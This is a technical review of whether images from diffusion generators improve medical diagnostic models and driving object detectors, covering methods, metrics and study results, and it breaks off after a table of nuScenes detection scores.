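# Training medical and driving perception systems on images made by generative models

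## What are generated training images, and why are they used?

A perception system is a model that identifies what is present in sensor data, such as a scan or a camera frame. For example, it might detect a collapsed lung in a chest X-ray or locate cyclists in a street. Developers train these systems on large collections of images, each paired with a label that gives the correct answer. Increasingly, they add images that a second model, the generator, has created from scratch or by substantially altering real ones. The perception system trained on these images is called the generator's downstream model.

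Suppose a developer types "large left pneumothorax" into a generator of chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, so that the lung partly or wholly collapses. It usually appears on an X-ray as a black area along the edge of the lung. The generator returns a new chest X-ray with the black area on the right-hand side of the image, where radiographs by convention show the patient's left. *RoentGen* (Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2022) describes an early generator of this kind, made by retraining Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose text-to-image model, on X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. The researchers could use short phrases to set the size and side of a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung.

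For a street scene, the input can be a list of boxes instead of a phrase. Each box represents one road user and gives its 3D position, size, orientation and category. *GAIA-2*, by Russell, Hu and colleagues, describes a generator from the driving company Wayve that projects these boxes into the view of each camera on the vehicle. The model then generates the road users, road and lighting in up to five video streams that are consistent with one another.

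### From noise to image

Both generators are latent diffusion models. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained another, ChexGen, on about 960,000 X-rays, each paired with text. ChexGen works in the way typical of such models.

An encoder first compresses a training image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent *z*. ChexGen's encoder shrinks each side eightfold, so an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. All later steps except the last operate on that grid, which saves a lot of computation.

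Training then spoils the latent on purpose. The procedure picks a random step *t* between 1 and 1,000 and mixes in Gaussian noise ε, random numbers from a bell curve:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The coefficient α falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. On ChexGen's schedule, the weights at step 500 are about 0.28 for the latent and 0.96 for the noise. By step 1,000, the latent's weight is about 0.006, so the result is almost entirely noise.

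A network receives the spoiled latent, the step number and the conditioning *c*, which is the input that tells the generator what to depict. It outputs an estimate of the noise, and training adjusts it to shrink the squared error

$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

averaged over images, steps and draws of noise. The text helps because it narrows down what lay under the noise: a dark band beside the lung is more likely to be real if the report mentions a pneumothorax. But the error covers the whole grid, and no term in it checks whether the finding is present. A small pneumothorax occupies few cells, so getting it wrong costs little. In driving, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, add a separate penalty for the region of the object they want in the scene, in order to control it precisely.

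To make a new image, the generator starts from a grid of pure noise. The network estimates the noise in it, and rearranging the first equation gives a rough guess at the clean latent:

$$\hat z = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The sampler mixes this guess with slightly less noise than before and repeats the process, 100 times in ChexGen. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. Each starting grid gives a different chest, so one prompt can yield as many images as the developer is willing to pay for. GAIA-2 uses a variant called flow matching, which mixes the latent and noise along a straight line and trains the network to predict the difference between them.

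An image generator must be trained on medical data to make useful medical training images. In a Stanford Medicine interview (2025), the radiologist Curtis Langlotz recalled that students who asked a general image generator for a chest X-ray got "kind of a cartoon" until they retrained it.

A generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generator, makes an image in a single pass. It is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. A physics-based simulator instead computes the image from explicit models of the body and the imaging device. One example is the VICTRE breast-imaging pipeline, which appears in *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI*, a research page from the FDA, the US medical-device regulator.

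### Conditioning and guidance

The conditioning can be as simple as a class name. For *MediSyn* (2024), Cho, Mathur and colleagues put class names from existing datasets into stock phrases such as "Dermoscopy image showing melanoma" and trained one generator across six medical specialties. Free text carries more detail. ChexGen accepts up to 120 tokens (words or parts of words), while Chambon and colleagues had a limit of 77 and had to drop the 14% of their report summaries that exceeded it. Phrasing also matters a good deal. The method in *JustLLMGRPO* (2026) trains only a language model that rewords the prompts, and this brought the generated X-rays much closer to real ones on a similarity score.

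A mask shows the location and shape of a pneumothorax more precisely than words can, because it marks the exact pixels that belong to it. Ji and colleagues froze the trained ChexGen and attached a ControlNet, a small network that feeds a mask or box into the denoising. They trained the ControlNet on about 21,000 annotated images.

In driving, the generator works from a layout of the scene. *MagicDrive* (2023) describes the whole scene with text and camera pose, the foreground with 3D boxes, and the background with a road map. *DiffPlace* (2026) adds an identifier for the particular place, because the other inputs only loosely specify the background. The boxes usually come from existing 3D annotations, and each one gives the generator the positions of its eight corners in the camera image. The *MoCA3D* (2026) model estimates those corners from a single photograph, which removes the need for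 annotations but means the generator relies on predicted corners.

Most generators strengthen the conditioning with a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training the developers blank out some of the prompts, 10% of them in Cho and colleagues' case, so the same network learns to denoise both with and without instructions. At sampling time it makes both estimates, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

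$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here ∅ is the empty prompt and *w* is the guidance scale. At *w* = 1 the prompt has its ordinary effect; Ji and colleagues set the scale to 4, as Chambon and colleagues had done. A higher scale makes the image follow the text more closely but preserves less of the variety in the data. With a high scale, the pneumothorax will probably be there, but the set may fill up with textbook cases and lack the faint ones that a perception system most needs in training. With a low scale, more images will fail to show what the prompt specified.

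### Where the label comes from

Hospitals label an X-ray after taking it, either by having a radiologist look at the image or by using software to extract the findings from the written report. For a generated image, the label exists before the image does, because the label is the instruction given to the generator or the record that instruction came from. Ji and colleagues used report summaries from real cases as prompts and gave each new image the disease labels of its source case. When a mask or box guided the generator, it became the label.

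Labelling generated images is cheap because each image takes its label from the instruction used to make it, so nobody has to look at the image. But the label is wrong when the image doesn't show what the instruction specified. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) edited real X-rays to add a nodule, and radiologists found the nodule in only 70% of them.

The word "large" in the pneumothorax prompt shows how exact the match may need to be. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs* applies two clinical definitions of a large pneumothorax. The American College of Chest Physicians sets the threshold at a 3 cm gap above the top of the lung. The British Thoracic Society sets it at 2 cm, measured lower, where the airways and vessels enter the lung. A generator trained on hospital reports learns what the reporting radiologists meant by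 "large", which may not match either definition.

Errors can also enter before the generator runs. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, caution that their disease labels come from rule-based software that extracts them from reports and may misread some. An image can then match its report and still have the wrong label. They discard images for which other models' estimates of sex, race and age do not match the prompt, but this screen does not cover the disease. Driving has a similar weakness, because an object detector produced the boxes that Russell and colleagues used to condition GAIA-2.

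### Why developers use generated images

One reason to use generated images is that real examples of some medical conditions and road events are rare. Ji and colleagues trained their disease classifier on 45,000 X-rays, of which 1,471 show a pneumothorax and only 829 show an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the heart and central chest. On the road, a recording car may never encounter the events that matter most for safety. Waymo (2026) gives a tornado and an encounter with an elephant as examples of scenes its generator can produce, although it offers them for simulation in general, not specifically for perception training.

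Generated images are also used to reduce imbalances between groups of patients. Moroianu and colleagues had 45,102 real training X-rays of White patients and 2,452 of Asian patients. They rewrote the prompt from every report for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic categories, and ended with 155,728 generated images for the White category and 97,903 for the Asian one. Fewer images remained in the Asian category because more of them failed the screen, which the researchers attribute to the generator probably having been trained on too few real examples. Rare diseases present the same difficulty. A generator can add a common finding to a chest unlike those in its training data, but it has no other source of information about a condition that rarely appears in that data. Ji and colleagues list rare conditions among the things that still need validation.

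Privacy law and hospital policy prevent most scans from leaving the hospital, but hospitals might be able to share generated images instead. Sharing them would still expose patients' scans if the generator has memorised its training images and reproduces them. Cho and colleagues found no copies among the outputs they checked, but they offer no formal guarantee.

Generated images can also reduce annotation work. Experts have to draw masks and 3D boxes by hand, but a generator can reuse one finished layout to show the same street in rain, at night or with different cars. Zeng and colleagues object that scenes built on old layouts repeat the old geometry, with every vehicle in the same position as before.

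### Four ways to use them

The most common use is to add generated images to real ones and train on the mixture. Ji and colleagues added one or two generated X-rays for every real one. Another use is replacement, in which the downstream model is trained only on generated images, for example because a hospital cannot release any real scans for privacy reasons.

In pretraining, the downstream model learns from generated images first and from real images afterwards. Moroianu and colleagues used 565,154 generated X-rays and then about 66,000 real ones. Training on real images last may correct some of what the model learned from the generator's mistakes. Pretraining also adds to the total amount of training, so a fair comparison has to give the model trained only on real data the same number of steps.

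Editing starts from a real image and changes part of it. Cooke and colleagues add a disease to a patient's X-ray and aim to leave the rest of the anatomy unchanged. Zeng and colleagues insert a 3D model of a vehicle or other object into real driving video. They choose where the object goes, so they can compute its bounding box from the geometry, and the rest of the scene keeps its original annotations. The generator produces less of the image this way, though the edited part still has to look realistic.

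### How researchers score the downstream model

The utility of generated images is how much adding them to a downstream model's training data changes the model's performance on real test images. Studies often use five measures of performance.

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of actual cases that the system finds. If 50 patients have a pneumothorax and the system flags 45 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. A system can reach 100% by flagging everyone, so the figure means little without the rate of false alarms.

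AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be calculated without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. For systems that detect many diseases, researchers usually report the average across diseases, which can hide a failure on one of them.

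Dice measures how well two outlines agree. It is twice the area they share, divided by the sum of their areas. If a radiologist marks 100 pixels as pneumothorax, the model marks 80, and 60 pixels are marked by both, Dice is 120/180, or 0.67. Ji and colleagues report Dice separately for X-rays with and without a pneumothorax, which is sensible because a model can score very well on healthy chests by marking nothing.

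Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual score for object detection. The evaluator ranks the system's detections by confidence and counts each as correct if it lies close enough to a real object. For X-rays, Ji and colleagues require the predicted and true boxes to overlap by at least half of the area they cover together. Precision is the share of correct detections up to a given point in the ranking, and average precision summarises this share as the system finds more of the objects. If a scene holds two cars and the system makes three detections, of which the first and third are correct, precision is 1 at the first car and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. If average precision for pedestrians is 0.50, mAP over the two classes is 0.67.

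The nuScenes detection score, or NDS, belongs to nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, filmed with six cameras. Its version of mAP matches detections to objects by the distance between their centres on the ground. NDS combines that mAP with five average errors for the objects the system did find, in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked:

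$$\text{NDS} = \tfrac{1}{10}\Big[\,5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,\text{error}_i)\big)\Big]$$

With an mAP of 0.40 and errors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the terms in the bracket add up to 2.0 + 3.2 = 5.2, and the NDS is 0.52. Papers often multiply both scores by 100. Half the weight of NDS depends on how accurately the system describes the objects it finds, so the score can rise while the system misses as many pedestrians as before.

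## Do generated medical images improve diagnostic models?

Diagnostic models usually improve a little when developers add generated images to the real scans in the training data, and usually get worse when generated images replace the real ones. The gains tend to be largest when real examples are scarce, or when the model is used at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies, and most of it concerns GANs rather than diffusion models.

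### A review of 160 studies

*Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2020 and September 2025. GANs made the images in 119 of them and diffusion models in 28. Where a study allowed it, the reviewers compared a downstream model trained with generated images against a matching one trained on real images alone.

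Adding generated images was associated with a median gain of 4.0% in AUC (the same measure as AUROC), 5.3% in recall and 7.8% in precision. Specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears, rose by 1.5%, and Dice, the score for outlines, by 1.2%. These figures are relative, so a 4.0% gain raises an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.83.

Models trained on generated images alone mostly did worse than models trained on real ones. Their median Dice was 10.2% lower, equivalent to a drop from 0.80 to about 0.72. The reviewers suggest that outlining benefits less from generated images because the image has to match its mask exactly along the lesion's edge, but they present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

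These medians give every comparison equal weight, so a study that tested several diseases or generators could count several times. A meta-analysis pools results by giving more weight to the more precise ones, which normally means that larger studies count for more. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues did not pool the results because doing so requires each study's sample size and some measure of variance, and this information was missing or incomplete in more than 80% of the studies. The median of 4.0% describes a typical published comparison, so a hospital can't use it to predict how much its own model would gain.

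The reviewers judged 60 of the studies (38%) to be at low risk of bias. They had some concerns about another 67 and serious concerns about 33. Statistical reporting was the weakest area, but the reviewers were also concerned about how well studies separated the generator's training data from the validation data. If a generator has trained on the test patients, its images can pass information about those patients to the downstream model, which then scores better than it would on new patients.

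A test set that includes generated images can also favour models trained on them. *CytoDiff* (2025), on images of single cells, reports better results from training on generated images alone than from mixing in real ones. But some cell types had as few as 16 real images, so the researchers added generated images to the test set as well. They acknowledge this possible bias.

Publication bias probably inflates the medians further. A team that builds a generator has little reason to write up a failure, and can try several mixtures of real and generated images and emphasise the one that worked. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which only one of eight mixtures beat the real images alone, and another study in which images approved by clinicians helped more than the unfiltered set. The usual statistical check for publication bias compares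 small studies with large ones, but it needs the variances that most of the 160 studies left out.

Folguera-Profitós and colleagues also excluded preprints and conference papers, where much of the work on diffusion models first appears. They left out microscopy and any method that transforms an existing image, such as adding a disease to a patient's real X-ray. The review omits several of the diffusion experiments below for one of these reasons or because they appeared too late.

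### Chest X-rays with a specified age, sex and race

The chest X-ray experiment by Moroianu and colleagues is more informative than most because they tested their diagnostic models on more than 137,000 X-rays from five institutions. They generated images with RoentGen-v2, which they made by further training Stable Diffusion 2.1 on about 68,000 X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital.

The researchers conditioned the generator on demographics by putting the patient's age, race and sex before the radiologist's summary, which required no new component. A prompt might read "62 year old Asian female. Large left pneumothorax." They then trained the text encoder and the denoising network together, and the generator learned how X-rays tend to differ with those words. To build the training set, they varied the sex and race in each prompt and picked an age within five years of the original.

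Three existing classifiers then screened the images. If the sex or race didn't match the prompt, or the age was off by more than seven years, the generator made a new image, up to three times. After these retries, 9.4% of the prompts still failed, nearly all because the race didn't match.

The generator was better at showing demographics than disease. Before filtering, the classifiers recognised sex in 100% of generated images and race in 98%, compared with 97% and 95% of real ones. The generator may exaggerate the cues these classifiers rely on. For five diseases, an existing classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.81 on generated images and 0.88 on real ones, so some signs of disease were probably faint, wrong or missing in the generated images.

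Moroianu and colleagues trained the same type of network in four ways: on 66,000 real X-rays, on 565,000 generated ones, on both together, and on the generated ones and then the real ones. The scores below are AUROCs averaged over seven findings and the label "no finding". Boston is the hospital that supplied the training data for both the generator and the diagnostic models.

| Training data | Boston (home) | Stanford | NIH, Maryland | Alicante, Spain | Hanoi, Vietnam |
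|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.661 | 0.721 | 0.641 |
| Generated only | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.753 | 0.635 |
| Real and generated mixed | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.696 | 0.753 | 0.641 |
| Generated, then real | 0.798 | 0.732 | 0.726 | 0.781 | 0.683 |

Training only on generated images lowered AUROC by 0.016 in Boston but raised it by 0.041 on the X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Mixing real and generated images made no significant difference in Boston or Hanoi and helped at the other three sites. Pretraining on generated images and finishing on real ones gave the highest score at every site, tied with mixing at Stanford. This pretraining raised average AUROC from 0.699 to 0.744, a relative gain of 6.5%.

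A model trained only on Boston's real X-rays may learn patterns specific to that hospital, such as its typical exposure or the kinds of patients who tend to have a given disease. Generated images that show the same findings in patients of different ages, sexes and races could weaken those associations, which might explain why images from a generator trained in Boston help in Maryland. The study doesn't test this explanation.

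### Differences between patient groups

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues popularized the claim that generated images make medical models fairer. They trained diffusion models on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs, generated images evenly across groups, and added them to the real training data. On chest X-rays from an outside institution, average AUC rose by a relative 5.2% and the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%.

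In their skin disease experiment, the researchers limited the training data to 100 images from the less common sex. Adding generated images raised sensitivity to high-risk conditions by a relative 63.5% on Australian patients, but the generator had trained on unlabelled images from the same Australian source. For tissue slides, the combined method raised accuracy at an unseen hospital by 48.5% over a model with no augmentation, but by only 3.2% over one trained with simple random colour changes, so most of the gain did not require a generator.

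Testing models on data from other sources is especially important for fairness. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that stopping models from using demographic shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but not on data from elsewhere.

Moroianu and colleagues tested for fairness at outside hospitals. They grouped patients by combinations of sex and race, or of sex and age, and subtracted the lowest group's AUROC from the highest group's. For sex and race, pretraining on generated images did not change this gap in Boston (0.149) and reduced it from 0.051 to 0.038 at Stanford. For sex and age, the gap fell from 0.114 to 0.085 at Stanford and from 0.210 to 0.168 on the NIH data, but grew from 0.295 to 0.315 in Alicante. Every group in Alicante scored higher than before, but the top score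 rose more than the bottom one. Many of these changes are small compared with their margins of error.

Pretraining raised the AUROC for nearly every group at every hospital that had the necessary records. The exception was Asian women in Boston, whose AUROC did not change significantly. They belong to the group with the fewest real X-rays.

The results for underdiagnosis are more consistent. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a finding whom the model labels "no finding", and who may therefore go without treatment. Pretraining narrowed the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates in all six comparisons, by 19.3% on average. In Alicante the gap fell from 0.603 to 0.490, so a patient with a finding in the highest-rate group was still 49 percentage points more likely to be labeled "no finding" than one in the lowest-rate group.

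The models trained only on generated images had the smallest gaps in underdiagnosis between sexes and between age groups, but they were less accurate overall than the pretrained models. A developer may therefore have to choose between the most accurate model and the one with the most even underdiagnosis rates.

It isn't clear that the demographic balance of the generated set produced these improvements, because none of the researchers' four training methods used a set of the same size with Boston's original mix of patients for comparison. Ktena and colleagues also warn that a biased generator can worsen inequities, for instance if it can produce only one typical version of a disease for some group of patients.

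### How much is due to size and pretraining?

The generated set in the chest X-ray experiment was more than eight times larger than the real one, and its size clearly explains part of the result. Models trained only on generated images needed at least 300,000 of them, or roughly four or five for each real X-ray, to match or beat the real-only model at the outside hospitals. In Boston, even 565,000 generated images could not make up for the missing real ones. The benefit of mixing real and generated images levelled off at about 300,000 generated images.

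A larger set also means more training, because each pass through it takes more steps. Moroianu and colleagues stopped training each model once its score on validation data had not improved for 20 passes. The real-only model had therefore probably learned most of what it could about Boston's X-rays, but further training might still have changed how well it did on X-rays from elsewhere. Moroianu and colleagues didn't test a real-only model trained for as many steps as the others. Ktena and colleagues gave all their methods the same number of steps and still found gains, so extra training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

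Generated images can also bring in information from outside the real training set. Stable Diffusion was trained on a very large set of web images before it was trained on any X-rays. RoentGen-v2 was also trained on radiologists' written summaries, which can describe where a finding is and how severe it is, while the downstream models received only 14 yes-or-no labels. Some of the gain may have come from the web images or the text. Comparing RoentGen-v2 with a generator trained from scratch on the same X-rays would help separate these effects.

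The pretrained model started from random weights and learned from generated X-rays first, while the other three started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It may have done better simply because half a million chest X-rays, even imperfect ones, are better preparation than everyday photographs. Pretraining on real X-rays from other hospitals might work better still, but the study didn't test this. In *Enhancing Fetal Plane Classification Accuracy with Data Augmentation Using Diffusion Models* (2025), pretraining on generated ultrasound images and finishing on real ones also beat mixing the two, for at least one of the classifiers.

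After pretraining, fewer than 10,000 real X-rays were enough to match a model trained only on the full set of 66,000 real ones. A hospital with 10,000 X-rays could not necessarily have got the same result by itself, because the generator needed the full Boston collection. But it could benefit from a generator or generated dataset released by a larger hospital, and Moroianu and colleagues have made theirs available.

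### Rare diseases and small hospitals

Two studies from 2025 looked at settings where real data is especially scarce. Both used GANs, so they are only indirect evidence about diffusion models.

Eckardt, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, used microscope images from 1,251 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), 236 healthy donors and 51 patients with acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL), a rare subtype. They replaced the real training images with generated ones in steps of 10% until none were real, and tested the model trained on each mix on real images. The table shows the results for training on all real and all generated images.

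| Task | Training images | Accuracy | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML or donor | All real | 97.0% | 0.996 | 0.943 |
| | All generated | 97.2% | 0.967 | 0.935 |
| APL or donor | All real | 97.2% | 0.994 | 0.934 |
| | All generated | 91.3% | 0.994 | 0.852 |
| AML or APL | All real | 97.7% | 0.992 | 0.980 |
| | All generated | 97.7% | 0.965 | 0.980 |

AUROC stayed above 0.95 at every step, and the researchers conclude that generated images are a viable substitute for real ones. The results for APL, the rare leukaemia, are a reason for caution. When the task was to tell APL from healthy marrow, AUROC did not change, but accuracy fell by almost six points and recall by eight. Unlike AUROC, accuracy and recall depend on the threshold for calling a case positive, and a model trained on generated images may need a different threshold on real ones. Accuracy on this task also varied, falling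 to 86.2% at 70% generated images and returning to 96.1% at 90%, as one might expect with so few patients.

In a second experiment, Eckardt and colleagues added generated images to the full set of real ones. Accuracy in telling APL from healthy marrow rose from 94.2% to 97.1%, while there was no clear benefit for the common leukaemia. But a model trained only on real images had reached 97.2% on the same APL task in the replacement experiment, so the gain is no larger than the difference between two real-only results. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that generated images help most with rare diseases.

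All the tests used patients from the same collection. According to the paper, the researchers trained the generator on the full groups of leukaemia patients, which would include those on whom they later tested the classifiers. The AUROCs were also high even though the generated donor images lacked megakaryocytes, the large cells that produce platelets.

Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, imitated a small hospital's situation. In bone scintigraphy, a radioactive tracer collects where bone is unusually active, which can reveal that a cancer has spread. The researchers used 181 scans from Brescia in Italy, only 11 of which showed signs of bone metastases. A model trained on these scans had an AUC of 0.436 in Brescia, which is worse than guessing, and between 0.487 and 0.626 at four other sites.

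They then added images from a generator trained on 9,170 patients in Vienna. Doubling the Brescia set with generated scans raised AUC by 0.12 on average, which was not statistically significant. With 50 generated scans for every real one, AUC rose by 0.33. Models trained only on generated scans did about as well, which suggests the Brescia scans contributed very little.

With the same set-up, generated scans gave a much smaller gain for cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart, raising AUC by 0.05 on average. Brescia had 68 positive scans, and the model trained only on real scans already had an AUC of 0.900 there and above 0.96 at the two outside sites that had any cases. The number of real positive cases may explain much of the difference in gain between the two diseases, although signs of amyloidosis may also be easier to recognise.

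The gain for metastases is large, but most of the information must have come from Vienna, where 1,055 patients had scans that suggested metastases. Haberl and colleagues did not train a model directly on Vienna's real scans, so the study does not measure how much was lost by sending generated scans instead. It does show that a generator can carry useful information from a large hospital to a small one when the real scans cannot leave. One of the four outside test sets also came from Vienna, though from later years, and the researchers advise more caution with that result. The gains also held on the other three, which came from Florence, Lisbon and China.

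Neither study shows that a generator can make up for a shortage of images of a disease that is rare everywhere. The RoentGen-v2 results don't resolve the question either, because Moroianu and colleagues kept each disease as common in the generated set as in the real one. They propose deliberately generating images of rare diseases as future work.

### When the benefit disappears

Generated images help less when a model already has plenty of real data. In *Modelling Stochastic Sensor Noise via Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Data Augmentation*, Fernandes, Barros and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to generate heart MRI scans from masks that marked the muscle and any scar tissue, then trained another model to outline the scar. With 100 real cases, adding 300 generated ones raised the Dice score for scar from 0.173 to 0.271 and recall from 0.173 to 0.363. The gains shrank as the number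 of real cases grew, and a larger share of generated scans did not always help more.

Even the improved model would be of little use in a clinic, because a Dice score of 0.271 means its outlines overlap little with the expert's. The generator was also trained on annotated scans from 600 patients, none of whom were in the test set. A hospital with only 100 annotated cases could not have built this generator, and one with 600 would have gained less from it. As with the bone scans, the method makes most sense when the institution that needs the model is not the one that has the data.

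In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung, in single CT slices. They gave every model 38,000 images so that none benefited from a larger training set. Their generator compresses each slice into 512 numbers. The researchers estimated how these numbers are distributed in slices with and without a clot, drew new sets of numbers from each distribution, and used a diffusion model to turn them into images.

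Over ten training runs, models trained on real images had an AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.862 for generated images and 0.865 for an equal mixture. The advantage of real images over each alternative was small but statistically significant. All three sets had the same number of images, so the mixture contained only half as many real slices as the real set. The experiment therefore tested replacing real images with generated ones rather than adding generated images to the full real set. The mixture also had a higher share of slices with clots, which makes the comparison less direct.

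The choice of generator made a larger difference. When Thalhammer and colleagues used an ordinary diffusion model conditioned directly on the label, AUC fell to 0.777. *CheXGenBench* (2025) found similar differences among chest X-ray generators. Classifiers trained on 20,000 images from the best one, Sana, matched or beat those trained on real data on 10 of 13 findings, while classifiers trained on images from several other generators fell well short on most or all of them. More images from a poor generator may not help. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found that increasing the share of generated trauma images did not reliably improve performance.

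Generated images may train worse classifiers than real ones even when a study finds no statistically significant difference. Hosseini and Serag (2025), in *Is synthetic data generation effective in maintaining clinical biomarkers?*, found no such difference between classifiers trained on real images of chests, retinas and breast tissue and classifiers trained on images generated by diffusion models. But the classifiers trained only on real images scored at least as well on every measure. For retinal scans, accuracy was 0.99 with real images and 0.96 with generated ones, so the error rate rose from about 1% to about 4%. The generated retinal set was about a tenth the size of the real one, which may explain some of this loss.

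The measured benefit of generated images can depend on where researchers test the model. Adding 565,000 generated X-rays to the real ones appeared to make no difference in tests in Boston, but it raised the same model's AUROC by about 0.03 at three of the four outside sites. Ktena and colleagues also found larger gains on outside data. Two other studies, by Hosseini and Serag and by Eckardt and colleagues, tested only on data from the same sources as their training images, so their results can't show whether generated images would help or hurt at another hospital.

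It also matters whether the generator has learned from the hospital's own scans. Thalhammer and colleagues repeated their experiment with scans from Stanford, which their diffusion model had not trained on, although they used Stanford's labelled scans to decide what to generate. The real training set, the generated training set and the test set now all represented Stanford patients. Training on real images gave an AUC of 0.928 and training on generated ones gave 0.872, a gap of 0.056, compared with 0.010 in the original experiment.

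## Do generated driving scenes improve object detection?

Generated scenes raise object detectors' scores on nuScenes, but most of the published gain shrinks or vanishes when a detector trained only on real images gets the same amount of training. In the best-controlled experiment, inserting new objects into real video raised mAP by 1.4 points, with most of the gain coming from buses, trailers and construction vehicles. The experiments are weak evidence about detection in rare, dangerous events.

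### Generating six camera views at once

The six nuScenes cameras have overlapping views, and the detectors in these experiments combine all six to locate objects in 3D. A generator therefore has to produce six videos that match. *Panacea* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator that later studies use as a benchmark. It takes 3D boxes and a road map from the annotations of a real scene. For each camera, software converts them into 19 image channels: 10 for object depth, and three each for the boxes, the road map and the viewing direction of each pixel. A ControlNet feeds these channels into the denoising process, and a text prompt sets the weather and time of day.

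The boxes specify where a van is in each view, but not its colour or model. If the generator denoised each view separately, the front camera might show the left half of a white van and the next camera the right half of a blue one. A detector that has to match the two halves would then learn from contradictory evidence.

Panacea reduces this problem with cross-view attention. At each denoising step, every patch of the view from camera *v* looks for related patches in the two neighbouring views and takes information from them:

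$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_v\,[K_{v-1},K_{v+1}]^{T}}{\sqrt{c}}\right)[V_{v-1},V_{v+1}]$$

*Q* holds a query for each patch in the view, and *K* and *V* hold the neighbours' keys and values. Each query, key and value is a list of *c* numbers. The product of a query and a key measures how well two patches match, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, so the half of the van in one view can influence the half in the next. A similar step links each patch to the same position in other frames.

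When Wen and colleagues removed the cross-view step from Panacea, cars changed appearance from one camera to the next and FID rose from 17.0 to 22.1. Even with this step, videos are not fully consistent across views and frames, especially when they are longer. Panacea's videos have only eight frames at two per second, which the survey *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) considers short and sparse for training.

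*WorldSplat* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) enforces agreement between camera views more directly. Its diffusion model generates a colour and a depth for every pixel, and marks the pixels that belong to things that can move. A decoder turns this into a single 3D scene made of Gaussians, which are soft-edged coloured blobs, each with a position, size and orientation. The system renders all the camera views from that scene, so the van keeps its shape and colour. It can also move the car's path up to four metres sideways and render what the cameras would have filmed from there. A second diffusion model then sharpens the renderings and fills in areas missing from the 3D scene, which could bring back some disagreement between views.

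### Inserting an object into real video

Editing real video avoids much of this difficulty, because the real background already agrees from one camera to the next. In *DriveEditor* (Liang, Yan and colleagues, 2024), the user supplies one picture of an object and a 3D box for each frame. The system blanks out the area where the object should go, and a diffusion model draws the object there at the right position and angle. The researchers trained the model by hiding objects in real nuScenes video and having it restore them. The method edits a single camera's view, and Zeng and colleagues point out that this limits its use for detectors that need all six camera views.

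With their own method, Dream4Drive, Zeng and colleagues insert 3D models that work for all six camera views. To build a model, they cut an object out of a real photograph, use an image generator to draw it from other angles, and convert those pictures into a 3D mesh. Since they know where each camera is, they can compute exactly how the mesh looks in every view. Other software extracts the depth, surface directions and edges of the background from the real video. The video generator combines these into a new video and adds the shadows and reflections that a pasted object would lack.

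### The published gains and the extra training behind them

The usual test adds generated scenes to the training data of StreamPETR, a detector that works on multi-camera video, and scores it on real nuScenes validation scenes. Zhu and colleagues report these results:

| Training data | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Panacea only | 22.5 | 36.1 |
| WorldSplat only | 29.2 | 41.7 |
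| Real and Panacea | 37.1 | 49.2 |
| Real and WorldSplat | 38.5 | 50.1 |

As with most medical images, replacing real driving scenes with generated ones worsens performance, while adding generated scenes to the real ones appears to improve it. Training on WorldSplat's scenes alone lowers mAP by 5.3 points compared with training on real scenes, and adding them to the real scenes raises it by 4.0 points.

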